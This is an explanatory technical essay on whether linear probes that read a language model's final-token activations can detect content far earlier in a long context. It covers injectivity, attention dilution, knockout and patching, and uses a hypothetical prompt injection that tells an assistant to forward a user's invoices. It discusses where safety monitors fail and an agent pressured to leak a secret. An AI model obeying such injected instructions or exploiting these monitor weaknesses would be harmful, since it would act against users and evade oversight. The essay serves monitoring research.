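# Can final-token probes detect properties of content far earlier in the context?

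## What a final-token probe is and what it is asked to find

A final-token probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model has computed internally at one position in a text, usually the last token before the model answers. It turns them into a score for some property, such as whether the user wants help with a cyberattack or whether a web page the model has read contains instructions from an outsider. Developers want such scores because they have to monitor very large numbers of conversations cheaply. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) tested probes for cyber-offensive requests, and its findings shaped the probes that Google DeepMind now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. Those probes combine readings from every token, whereas a final-token probe takes a single reading, and the text that matters may lie thousands of tokens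 before it. Whether the probe can still detect a property of that text depends on how the model moves information between positions.

### From text to activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For each token position, it then computes a vector, a list of d numbers called the activation or hidden state. The vector starts as a fixed code for the token and passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) examines small models including Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers and a d of 2,048.

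Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Each layer has two parts that write to it. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network, transforms each position separately. Leaving aside some rescaling, the update at every layer is:

new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

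Each layer can only add to the residual stream, so what it writes stays there until a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do this to clear space for other information.

Only attention moves information between positions. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value from the activation at every position, and each of these is a shorter vector than the activation. To update position t, the head compares the query at t with the keys at the positions that t can attend to, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the residual stream at t. If a head puts a weight of 0.9 on one token 5,000 positions back, most of what it adds comes directly from that token, without passing through the text in between.

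The models at issue use causal attention, so the computation at each position can draw only on that position and earlier ones. Only the last position has access to the entire input, which is why *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) treats it as the natural place to look for any computation that depends on the full text. However, a position can have access to a sentence without containing any information about it.

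Later text never alters the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the model can compute them once and store them for reuse in what is called the key-value cache. Information about a long transcript is therefore held both in the activations at the last position and in the cached keys and values of every earlier token. A final-token probe reads only the activations at the last position, while the model can also use the cache at every step.

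A model first processes all the prompt's tokens in one pass, called prefill. It then uses the final-layer activation at the last position to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a decoding procedure picks one (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). Generation appends that token, computes activations for the new position using the stored keys and values, and repeats. Final-token probes usually read the activation at the end of prefill. Kazei chooses this position because it is one linear step from the first answer token, is not yet contaminated by generated text, and summarises the whole prompt. Assuming that it summarises the whole prompt is harmless for Kazei's prompts, which are single factual questions, but the assumption would need evidence for a prompt of tens of thousands of tokens.

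### The probe, its threshold and its errors

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight of its own, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b

For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe has 2,048 weights and one constant. The weight vector w is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far the activation h lies along it.

To train the probe, a researcher collects labelled texts, runs the model over them without changing its weights, and saves the activation at the readout position from one chosen layer. Researchers usually fit the probe with logistic regression, which *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) applies to the last token of a sentence. Logistic regression uses a squashing function to turn the score into a probability p, and picks w and b to minimise the average of −log p over positive examples and −log(1−p)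 over negative ones, with a penalty on large weights. A cruder method, which often does well too, sets w to the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones.

A monitor also needs a threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) studied AI agents under pressure from another agent to reveal a secret. It set the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate, meaning that 5% of harmless calls to the model would raise an alarm. At this threshold, a probe on the last input token of Qwen3-32B caught 82% of the calls in which the agent was about to leak the secret.

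AUROC summarizes performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A high AUROC can hide poor detection at low false-positive rates. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a probe with a mean AUROC above 0.95 on development data, yet the paper's best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%. Even that rate would give a busy service ten thousand false alarms for every million harmless conversations.

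A single late reading is appealing mostly because it needs little compute and storage. The model has already computed h, so the monitor adds only one multiplication per number in h. McKenzie and colleagues report that probes use six orders of magnitude less compute than a language model that reads the same text, and Kramár and colleagues report a saving of more than 10,000-fold. Both figures are for probes that read many tokens, so a single reading takes even less compute. In a model with activations 4,096 numbers wide, at two bytes each, one layer's activations for a 40,000-token transcript take up about 330 megabytes, compared with 8 kilobytes for the last position alone.

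The other advantage of a final-token probe is that it produces a score before the model writes anything, whereas an output filter has to wait for the text and then recognise the problem in it. If the model is an agent that can send messages or delete files, the earlier score may let someone intervene before it acts.

### Present, decodable, used

When a probe scores well, people tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence by saying that the model "knows" an injected instruction is there.

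The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that the last activation differs depending on whether the earlier text had the property, in a way that some function could recover. This is easily met, because changing one word far back will usually shift the last activation a little. But the shift may appear only in the final decimal places, where no practical monitor could use it.

Linear decodability is a stronger condition than presence. It requires that a classifier of the form w·h + b, fitted on some examples, also work on others. A property that fails this test may still be present in a form that only a nonlinear probe can extract. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, lists inferring "not encoded" from low probe accuracy among the improper uses of probing. But a sufficiently expressive probe can memorise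 an arbitrary task whatever the model encodes, as Davies and Khakzar (2024) point out in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. One check, described by Barez and colleagues, is to train the same probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy on the real labels is poor evidence about the activation.

A probe can also score well without detecting what it was meant to find. Kazei tests whether a probe for made-up answers reads the model's state or only the question by comparing it with classifiers that get only features of the prompt. Adding the activation improved predictions of which answers Qwen3-1.7B would get right by about 3 percentage points or less. A probe for earlier content is meant to detect something in the prompt, so the test there should be whether its score follows the injected instruction or something that happened to accompany it in the training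 data.

The third claim is that the model uses the information, meaning that its output would change if the information were removed. Only an intervention can establish this. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a clear case of information that was decodable but not used. When the model gave the wrong value, a linear probe on its final layer still recovered the correct one with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance.

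Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analyzed a truthfulness probe that reads the last prompt token of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits an activation into many separate features, and ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing shared features flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, while removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Conversely, in models that count objects in images, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) identifies positions where swapping activations changes the answer, although probes recover little of the count there.

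A probe used as a monitor only needs the information to be decodable, whether or not the model uses it. Barez and colleagues defend probes on this ground, arguing that a monitor has to detect but need not explain. However, whether the model uses the information can affect whether the probe keeps working. If the model has no use for the information at the last position, training does not obviously favour keeping it there, and a probe that finds it in one model or prompt layout may not find it in another.

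### Four kinds of target

For example, an assistant might read files and web pages for a user in a transcript of 40,000 tokens. At token 3,000, a web page contains a 40-token instruction from an outsider to forward the user's invoices to an unfamiliar address. This is a prompt injection, a command hidden in material that the model should treat as data. The rest of the transcript is ordinary, and a probe reads the activation at the final token. The instruction makes up a thousandth of the text and ends almost 37,000 tokens before the token the probe reads.

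A probe could be used to find a specific fact from one span, such as which address the instruction named, so that all the evidence is in a few tokens. *Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) tested a simple version of this by hiding personal data in documents of up to 2,048 tokens. A probe with one vector per document detected the data with 72% accuracy, while probes with access to every position reached 100%. The paper calls the weaker probe a last-token probe but also describes its input as an average over positions, so the result is stronger evidence against using a single vector in general than against using the last token in particular.

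By contrast, thousands of tokens can provide evidence of a property of the whole text, such as its topic or sentiment, and the recent ones may be enough. A probe at token 40,000 that correctly identifies the topic as accounting could be relying entirely on the last page, so its success is little evidence that it can detect content from much earlier. But whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, and McKenzie and colleagues found that their last-token probe did consistently badly on that question.

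An event is something that happened at one point in the context, in this case the model reading an injected instruction. The evidence is as local as it is for a specific fact, but the probe only has to answer yes or no. It could answer correctly even if the last position held no information about the address or the invoices.

Finally, a probe can look for the model's current state or coming action, such as whether it is about to forward the invoices. Raghav's probe and probes for evaluation awareness, a model's internal distinction between a test and real use, are of this kind. Raghav's probe also fired on disclosures that the rules allowed, which suggests that it tracked the coming disclosure more than the breach. Such states mostly do show up reliably at the last token, as one might expect, since it is next to the output they influence. However, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*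 (2026) found that the last-token reading worked on five models but stayed near chance at all but the first few layers of a sixth.

Only the specific fact, the whole-text property and the event concern earlier content. If the model read the instruction but ignored it, a probe for the event should give a high score and a probe for the coming action a low one. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) shows how easily an evaluation can confuse these two targets. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained to distinguish unsafe runs from all others. It perfectly separated runs with an injection from clean ones (AUROC 1.000), even though the agent behaved safely in every run compared. Among attacked runs, it was poor at predicting, before the agent acted, which would become unsafe (AUROC 0.672). A logistic probe trained only on attacked runs reached 0.853. A high score for one target is therefore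 no evidence about the other.

In a model with full causal attention, the computation at token 40,000 can attend directly to the stored keys and values of the 40-token instruction at token 3,000. But the model learned to predict text rather than to keep a record of what it has read. If nothing in the recent text makes the instruction relevant, information about it may stay in those keys and values and never enter the one activation that the probe reads.

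## How much of the context can be in one late activation

In principle, the last activation is enough to identify the whole text before it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that language models are almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts produce different activations at the last token. So the 40,000-token transcript with the injected instruction and the same transcript without it end in different activations, even if nothing in the last 37,000 tokens refers to the instruction. But an earlier theorem shows that some different texts produce activations so close that computers store them as the same numbers. The two results are compatible because activations can differ by too little for a probe to tell them apart.

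### The injectivity theorem

The theorem covers transformers with causal attention, a finite vocabulary and a maximum context length. Every component must be a real-analytic function of the model's parameters, meaning that a power series describes it near any point. Softmax, which turns attention scores into weights, and common activation functions such as GELU qualify. The initial parameters must be drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training must run for a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one, no two different prompts produce the same final-layer activation at the last token.

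The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' last activations as a function of the parameters. This function is real-analytic, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. Finding one setting of the parameters that separates the prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts first differ at some early token, one can set an attention head at the last position to put almost all its weight on that token and copy it forward. Random initialisation therefore has zero probability of giving the two prompts the same last activation. Since there are finitely many prompts, this holds for all pairs at once. Gradient steps cannot map a region with volume into a set without any, so training does not make the activations equal either.

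The attention head in this proof is what a monitor would need, but the proof requires it only for one hand-picked setting of the parameters. This doesn't imply that a trained model has such a head. The theorem also holds for a randomly initialised model, so injectivity is not evidence that a model has registered an instruction in any useful sense.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from sources including Wikipedia, web pages and Python code, and compared the last activations of about 5 billion pairs. They found no collisions at any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two last activations was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last, and the collision threshold was one millionth. In another test, they took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each,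 and compared 343 billion pairs per model. They again found no collisions.

Neither test resembles the monitoring problem. One uses randomly chosen prompts, which differ almost everywhere, including in their final words. The other appends tokens and compares activations at the position of those tokens. A closer test would use pairs of long transcripts that differ in 40 tokens near the start and are identical after that.

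### Getting the text back

If every prompt produces a different activation, it should be possible to recover the prompt from the activation. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm for this, SIPIT, but it needs the activations at all positions of one layer. It starts at the first token and tries candidates until the computed activation matches the observed one. It then keeps that token and moves to the next position, where only one token is unknown. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) also inverts GPT-2 from its last-layer activations, and recovers content words almost perfectly. SIPIT's token-by-token search does not work with only the final token's activation, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

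Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) attempted an approximate version in *Rep2Text*. They trained a small network to translate one last-token activation into a form that a second language model could take as input, and had that model write out the original text. It recovered about half the words in 16-token Wikipedia passages. With Llama-3.1-8B, word overlap with the original fell from about 0.60 for 8-token passages to 0.36 for 64-token ones. With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, overlap was 0.30 at both 128 and 256 tokens, though some of that presumably comes from common words that any two English passages share.

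The decoder recovered the topic better than the details. One passage covered submissions to the 37th Academy Awards for Best Foreign Language Film and mentioned 18 films, but the decoder's version covered the 80th awards and mentioned 14. A monitor that has to identify which address an instruction named would need the kind of detail the decoder got wrong, though a better decoder might recover more.

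### Activations that come too close

A year before the injectivity theorem, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved a result in *Transformers need glasses!* that seems to contradict it. They compare a sequence of n tokens with the same sequence after its last token is repeated once. If the token representations stay within fixed limits and positional information fades to zero with distance, the final activations of the two sequences become arbitrarily close as n grows, which they call representational collapse. This happens because attention takes a weighted average, and one extra token changes an average over n tokens less as n increases. The repetition matters because both sequences then end in the same token, so the residual stream at the last position starts from the same vector. If the last tokens differed, the residual stream would carry that difference forward.

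The two activations can still differ at every finite length, as injectivity requires. But models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, and rounding can erase smaller differences. Barbero and colleagues asked Gemma 7B to count the ones in a string of ones, and compared its activations for strings whose lengths differed by one. The difference was near the limit of machine precision at about 50 tokens. It shrank more slowly with randomly sampled digits. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the activations well apart.

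The theorem does not imply that an instruction at token 3,000 is lost by token 40,000. Strings of ones are an extreme case, and 40 tokens of distinctive instruction are much easier to detect than one more repetition. The theorem also depends on its assumption about positions. Barbero and colleagues show that for the sequences 1010… and 0101…, the difference in attention weights does not fade with length.

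Barbero and colleagues' other theorem, which deals with distance directly, gives an upper bound on how much the final activation can change when the input at an earlier token changes slightly. The bound is a constant times a sum over all the routes from the earlier token up through the layers to the last position, with each route weighted by the attention along it. They derive it by treating the attention weights and normalisation steps as constant. They relate the result to over-squashing, a term from research on graph neural networks for the loss of information when too much has to fit into one vector of fixed size.

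Early text has more routes to a late activation than recent text does. Over two layers, information from token 3,000 can reach token 40,000 by 37,001 routes, one for each position where it could be after the first layer, compared with 11 routes from token 39,990. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) describes early tokens as having a longer runway. But having more routes does not guarantee that any information gets through, since thousands of routes with tiny weights may add up to very little.

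Later work found that trained models limit this mixing. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives much of a head's attention weight although it means little. Its value vector is small, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that 46% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B, and 78% in the 405B model, give the first token at least 80% of their weight on average. In small models they trained, sinks were almost absent with contexts of 128 tokens and common with longer ones. They argue that sinks prevent over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes the activations at different positions too similar. Changing "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B affected later activations much more when they had removed the first token.

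Attention sinks help a final-token probe by helping keep activations distinct, but they also weaken the trace that an ordinary change in distant text leaves at later positions. One head in Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token. A similar head that responded to injected instructions could carry information about them to the last position almost intact, but it would add almost nothing when its condition wasn't met.

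### Different, but not detectable

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, connects the two sets of results through the margin, which is the smallest distance between the last activations of any two prompts in a set. As long as each activation moves by less than half the margin, no two can collide. Rounding each of the d numbers in an activation to a grid is therefore safe if the grid's step is smaller than the margin divided by √d, which is 64 for Llama-3.1-8B. In tests on that model, rounding activations to 8 bits produced no collisions, while rounding to 4 bits made 1,713 pairs of prompts identical. Nikolaou and colleagues saw no collisions in 4-bit models, but there the rounding applied to the weights.

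Even at 16 bits per number, some long texts must share an activation with another text. An activation of 4,096 numbers holds at most 65,536 bits. With a vocabulary of about 128,000, each token takes about 17 bits to specify, so an arbitrary text of 40,000 tokens takes about 680,000. Beyond about 3,900 tokens, there are more possible texts than possible activations. Most of those texts are gibberish, so two real transcripts may never share an activation, but the theorem cannot hold literally for the numbers a computer stores.

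von Strauss also reports that the distance between activations per differing token shrinks as prompts grow from 16 to 512 tokens. This sounds like direct evidence that single edits matter less in long contexts, but much of it may be arithmetic. The prompts are unrelated texts that differ at nearly every position, so the number of differing tokens grows with length, and dividing by it gives a smaller result even if the distances stay the same.

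A probe needs far more separation than it takes to survive rounding, because its score also varies for reasons unrelated to the instruction. Suppose that scores for harmless transcripts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the instruction shifts the curve without changing its shape. The theorem holds whether the shift is 0.01, 1 or 3, but the AUROC is 0.503 for the first, which is barely better than chance, 0.76 for the second and 0.98 for the third.

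A property may not be linearly decodable even from well-separated activations. Suppose two numbers in the activation are each +1 or −1, and the property holds when they are equal. The four combinations are far apart, but no straight line separates the two equal ones from the two unequal ones. A cryptographic hash is a more extreme example. It gives practically every text its own code of fixed length, yet a classifier trained on the codes could not identify which new texts contain an injection.

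Distinct activations make the training data easy to fit. Unless the activations are specially aligned, a linear probe on 4,096 numbers can fit any labels for up to 4,097 examples. So if a probe perfectly separates a few thousand training transcripts, that is no evidence that it has found the property.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the cause is not missing information. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but it gives little assurance that a monitor will work in practice. *InfoFlow* (Yu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the size of the network needed to pack several tokens into one vector and recover them grows exponentially with the number of tokens. A yes-or-no property can be much easier to read if the model computes it somewhere and attention brings the answer to the last position.

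### What one attention head can bring forward

How much of a distant instruction reaches the last position depends first on the weight that attention heads give it. Softmax makes each token's weight proportional to e raised to its score. Suppose that m relevant tokens all score δ higher than the other n − m tokens. The factor common to all the scores cancels, and the relevant tokens together receive

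share = m·e^δ / (m·e^δ + n − m)

In the running example, m is 40 and n is 40,000.

| Score advantage δ | Share of the head's weight on the instruction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 5.2% |
| 6.9 | 50% |
| 9.1 | 90% |

The instruction's share reaches one half when m·e^δ equals n − m, which requires δ to be ln(39,960/40), or about 6.9. Each tenfold increase in context length adds about 2.3 to the required δ. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives the same logarithmic growth for a single relevant token. If δ stays at 6.9, the instruction's share falls from 91% in a context of 4,000 tokens to 9% in one of 400,000.

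*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that with a finite vocabulary, every token's attention weight eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the context length n grows, because attention scores stay within fixed limits. But with a score advantage of 15, the instruction would keep half the weight in contexts of up to 130 million tokens. At 40,000 tokens, this dilution by itself does not stop a head from recovering the instruction.

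Trained heads can produce score advantages of the required size. To give one token 80% of the weight in a 1,000-token prompt, as many heads do with the first token, a head has to score it about 8.3 above the rest. However, weight on the first token reduces the weight left for the instruction. If the first token scores 8.3 above the background, an instruction with an advantage of 6.9 gets about 16% of the weight instead of half.

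A probe can detect an instruction much more easily from a selective head than from an unselective one. Suppose one number in the value vectors is on average a standard deviation higher for instruction tokens than for others, and otherwise varies independently from token to token. A head that weights all 40,000 tokens equally reduces the random variation to 1/200 of a standard deviation. The instruction raises the average by 1/1,000 of a standard deviation, a fifth of that variation, so a probe on that number alone would have an AUROC of about 0.56. A head that puts half its weight on the instruction raises the average by half a standard deviation, which makes detection nearly perfect. Real text is harder for the unselective head because tokens in the same document resemble one another, so their variation does not average out. Probes that average over tokens themselves dilute the signal in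 a similar way.

Whether a head is selective depends on how well the query at token 40,000, which mostly reflects the recent text and whatever earlier layers have brought in, matches the keys at the instruction. If the user has just asked about forwarding invoices, the instruction may match well. If the user has asked how to fill in a tax form, only a head that responds to commands on any subject would select the instruction, not one that retrieves relevant material. Having the second-highest score would not help much either. Yu and colleagues prove that a softmax head can efficiently retrieve only the token with the highest score, and that recovering a lower-ranked one requires a network whose size grows exponentially with the length of the text.

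Some newer designs counter dilution. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes retrieval failures at a million tokens to dilution, and considers multiplying the attention scores by a factor that grows with log n, or limiting attention to a shortlist of documents. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero, so the selected tokens keep their share of the attention at any context length. This would help a final-token probe if the model selects the instruction. If it doesn't, the instruction gets zero weight instead of the 0.1% it would get under softmax.

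### Indirect routes

Information about the instruction can also reach the last position in several steps. At token 3,100, a head needs an advantage of only about 4.3 to put half its weight on the instruction, because there are fewer other tokens. The activation at token 3,100 then holds some information about the instruction, and token 40,000 can attend to that token instead of the original. This second step is hard if only one token holds a copy, because a single token among 40,000 needs an advantage of 10.6 to receive half the weight. If 1,000 later tokens hold copies, an advantage of 3.7 is enough. The tokens that hold these copies are often punctuation or other markers.

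Several layers can also do things that one layer cannot do efficiently. Yu and colleagues study the task of finding the two tokens in a sequence whose vectors are closest to opposite in direction. With two layers, each token can first find its own best partner, and the last position can then pick the best pair. A single layer would need a network whose size grows exponentially with sequence length. By analogy, an early layer could mark the 40 tokens as a command that does not come from the user, and a later head at token 40,000 could detect that mark without matching the wording.

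Detection also depends on the layer at which the information reaches the last position. The residual stream tends to grow with depth, so an early layer's output becomes a smaller fraction of what a late layer reads, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out. An instruction that reaches the last position in an early layer may therefore be easier to detect in the middle layers than at the end, but one that arrives in a late layer will be missing from the middle layers.

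## Tracing when earlier content reaches the last position

Researchers can test whether a trained model moves information from a given piece of earlier text into the activation at the last position, and at which layer. They either block the attention through which the information would have to travel or copy an activation from one run of the model into another, and then measure what changes.

### Blocking attention

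Attention knockout relies on the fact that only attention moves information between positions. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, to find out how a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model normally and record the probability p of its answer.
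2. Pick a receiving position, usually the last one, and the source positions whose influence is in question.
3. In every head of a few consecutive layers, set the attention scores from the receiving position to the sources to minus infinity. Softmax then gives the sources a weight of exactly zero, and the other positions share the head's full weight.
4. Run the model again, record the new probability p′, and compute the relative change, (p′ − p)/p.
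5. Slide the window of layers up by one and repeat.

The result is a curve showing how much the block changes the answer's probability at each depth. If the probability falls from 0.50 to 0.20 when the block covers layers 20 to 28, the relative change is −60%, and the answer depended on information passing directly between those positions in those layers.

Geva and colleagues used GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion). Their prompts came from CounterFact, a collection of facts, each with a subject (Beats Music), a relation (is owned by) and an attribute (Apple). For each model, they kept about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. The windows covered 9 layers in GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J, a little under a fifth of each model's depth.

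Blocking the last position's attention to the subject cut the answer's probability by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the middle and upper layers. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation, cut the probability by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. So the last position receives information about the relation first and about the subject later. This order was the same whether the subject or the relation came first in the sentence.

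Part of the damage came from blocking attention to the first token, which hurts these models whatever that token is. Many prompts begin with the subject, so blocking the subject often blocked the first token too. When Geva and colleagues left the first token open, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%. Attention sinks would explain this, because a head that can't put the attention it doesn't need elsewhere on the first token has to put it on tokens that carry meaning.

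They also tested which subject token mattered by letting the last position attend to only one subject token at a time. The model could usually still predict the answer if this was the last subject token. Otherwise, the answer typically lost 50% to 100% of its probability. The last subject token is the only one that can attend to the whole name, and by the upper layers, many words associated with the subject can be read from its activation. This suggests that the end of a 40-token instruction may matter more than its first words.

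The last position receives narrower information than the subject token holds. In 68% of GPT-2's prompts, the attention update to the last position in at least one layer ranked the final answer above every other token. In the subject token's activation at that stage, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average. Attention had selected the attribute specified by the relation. A probe on the upper layers might therefore find "Apple" at the last position but little else about Beats Music.

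### The order in other models

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) repeated the knockout on multilingual models in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) adapted it to Mamba in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*. Mamba carries a running state from token to token instead of using softmax attention, but each layer can still be written as a table of weights between pairs of tokens, so the researchers set the relevant entries to zero. They used 672 CounterFact prompts that every model in the comparison completed correctly.

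| Model | Layers blocked at once | When the subject matters | When the rest of the prompt matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (48 layers) | 9 | Middle to upper layers | Earlier than the subject |
| GPT-J (28 layers) | 5 | Middle to upper layers | Earlier than the subject |
| XGLM (32 layers) | 6 | Later layers | Most in early layers, but until the end |
| EuroLLM (42 layers) | 7 | Later layers | Early and again late |
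| mT5 (24 decoder layers) | 4 | After layer 15 | Early and again late |
| Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 | 9 | Late-intermediate layers | Later layers |

The subject reached the last position late in every model, including versions of Llama 3 and Mistral that Endy and colleagues also tested, but the relation did not always arrive early. In the multilingual models the two overlapped, and in Mamba the relation mattered late.

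Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, found a similar pattern without blocking anything. They applied the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activation into next-token predictions, to the last position of Llama-3.2-3B. For a prompt about Thailand's official religion, the relation word "religion" should become the top prediction before the answer "Buddhism" does. The relation word was the top prediction at layer 16 for 43% of English prompts. Correct answers began to appear at layer 15 and peaked at layer 21 of 28. A probe for the answer at layer 12 of this model would probably be too early.

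### Swapping activations between runs

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one respect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the second prompt, overwrites a chosen activation (say, the one at the last position after layer 15) with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers run. If the output moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", the copied activation held information about which landmark the prompt named. The comparison does not measure anything the two prompts share, such as being English sentences about places.

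By convention, the clean run shows the behaviour of interest and the corrupted run does not. Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with two logic gates. If the output needs both A and B, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks the output. If either A or B is enough, restoring A alone restores the output, but corrupting A alone has no effect because B is still intact.

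Fierro and colleagues used patching to find out what the last position contains at each layer. They copied the last position's activation from "The capital of France is" into the same layer of a run on "The language spoken in Germany is". When they did this at some middle layers, the model answered "Berlin". The copied activation must have specified that the answer should be a capital, but not yet which one, because the model took the country from the second prompt. At later layers the model answered "Paris", so the copied activation already contained the answer.

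A knockout could not have shown this because, as Endy and colleagues point out, it shows that something important passed between two sets of tokens in certain layers, but not what passed. Patching identifies the content, since the two prompts differ only in a known way, but provides less information about the route. An activation copied at layer 20 includes everything that reached that position in layers 1 to 20, by whatever path. Path patching, which lets the copied activation affect only one chosen component, combines some advantages of both methods but requires many more runs.

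### What a probe at a given layer can read

A probe at layer L can read only information that has reached its token position by layer L. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with a three-layer model that learned whether statements were true. At a later token, true and false cases became linearly separable only after the second layer copied the signal from an earlier token.

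A knockout curve therefore suggests which layers to probe. If blocking a span has the largest effect in layers 11 to 15, a probe at layer 8 will probably fail, and layers 15 to 20 are a sensible place to start. The MLPs may need another layer or two to make the span's information linearly decodable. Much later layers are riskier because the norm of the residual stream keeps growing.

Training a separate probe at every layer takes little compute and shows directly which layer works best. A trace is still useful because it can show whether a good score comes from the distant text at all, and whether a bad score comes from probing too early a layer. But a curve based on the model's answer, like those of Geva and colleagues, may be unsuitable for this, because a probe can read information that doesn't affect the answer.

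Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) demonstrate the problem in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained models with two layers and one attention head on strings of nested brackets of 20 to 40 types. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open. The models did this with at least 98% accuracy even when the opening bracket was ten or more positions back.

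Linear probes on the final activations could also predict nesting depth, with a correlation of 0.67 with the true values, and the distance between brackets in the nesting structure, with a correlation of 0.35. Yet removing the depth direction from the activations did not reduce accuracy in the harder versions of the task. Removing the two directions that best encoded distance did not reduce accuracy either, although removing two random directions reduced it by about 20 percentage points.

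Blocking the single attention link from the closing bracket to its partner, however, cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a random link. Patching then located the step in the second layer's attention. Restoring the closing bracket's activation just before that attention repaired none of the corrupted predictions, while restoring it just after repaired all of them. The second result follows from the architecture, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, because the restored activation determines everything that comes after, so the first result is the informative one.

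"Decodable but not used" slightly overstates the depth and distance results. The probes read the final layer, by which point the model had already found the opening bracket, so removing information there could hardly disrupt the search. When Sharma and colleagues instead removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys of the second layer, attention to the correct bracket, normally above 0.98, fell by 0.78 to 0.89. The model seems to have used this information earlier, leaving a remnant in the final layer that the probe could read but that a trace based on the model's answer would miss.

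*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in an ordinary language model, Gemma-2-2B. It traced which of the model's internal features contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which contributed to the next token. Removing the features that mattered only to the probe reduced its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the features that mattered only to the next token changed that token every time but left the average score at 101.8. The two sets of features were less separate for a truthfulness probe, where removing the features that mattered only to the probe also changed a quarter of the next tokens.

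The remedy is to measure the probe's score instead of the answer's probability. Neither procedure requires the measured quantity to be a probability. For example, the software library *reward-lens* (2026) applies patching to reward models, which output a score for a response.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran a knockout of this kind in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, on 12 models, using probes that predict whether an answer is made up. For a probe at layer k, they blocked all later positions from attending to the key words of the question in every layer up to k. The probe's prediction changed in some cases, while its probability hardly moved in others. Blocking randomly chosen question words had much less effect.

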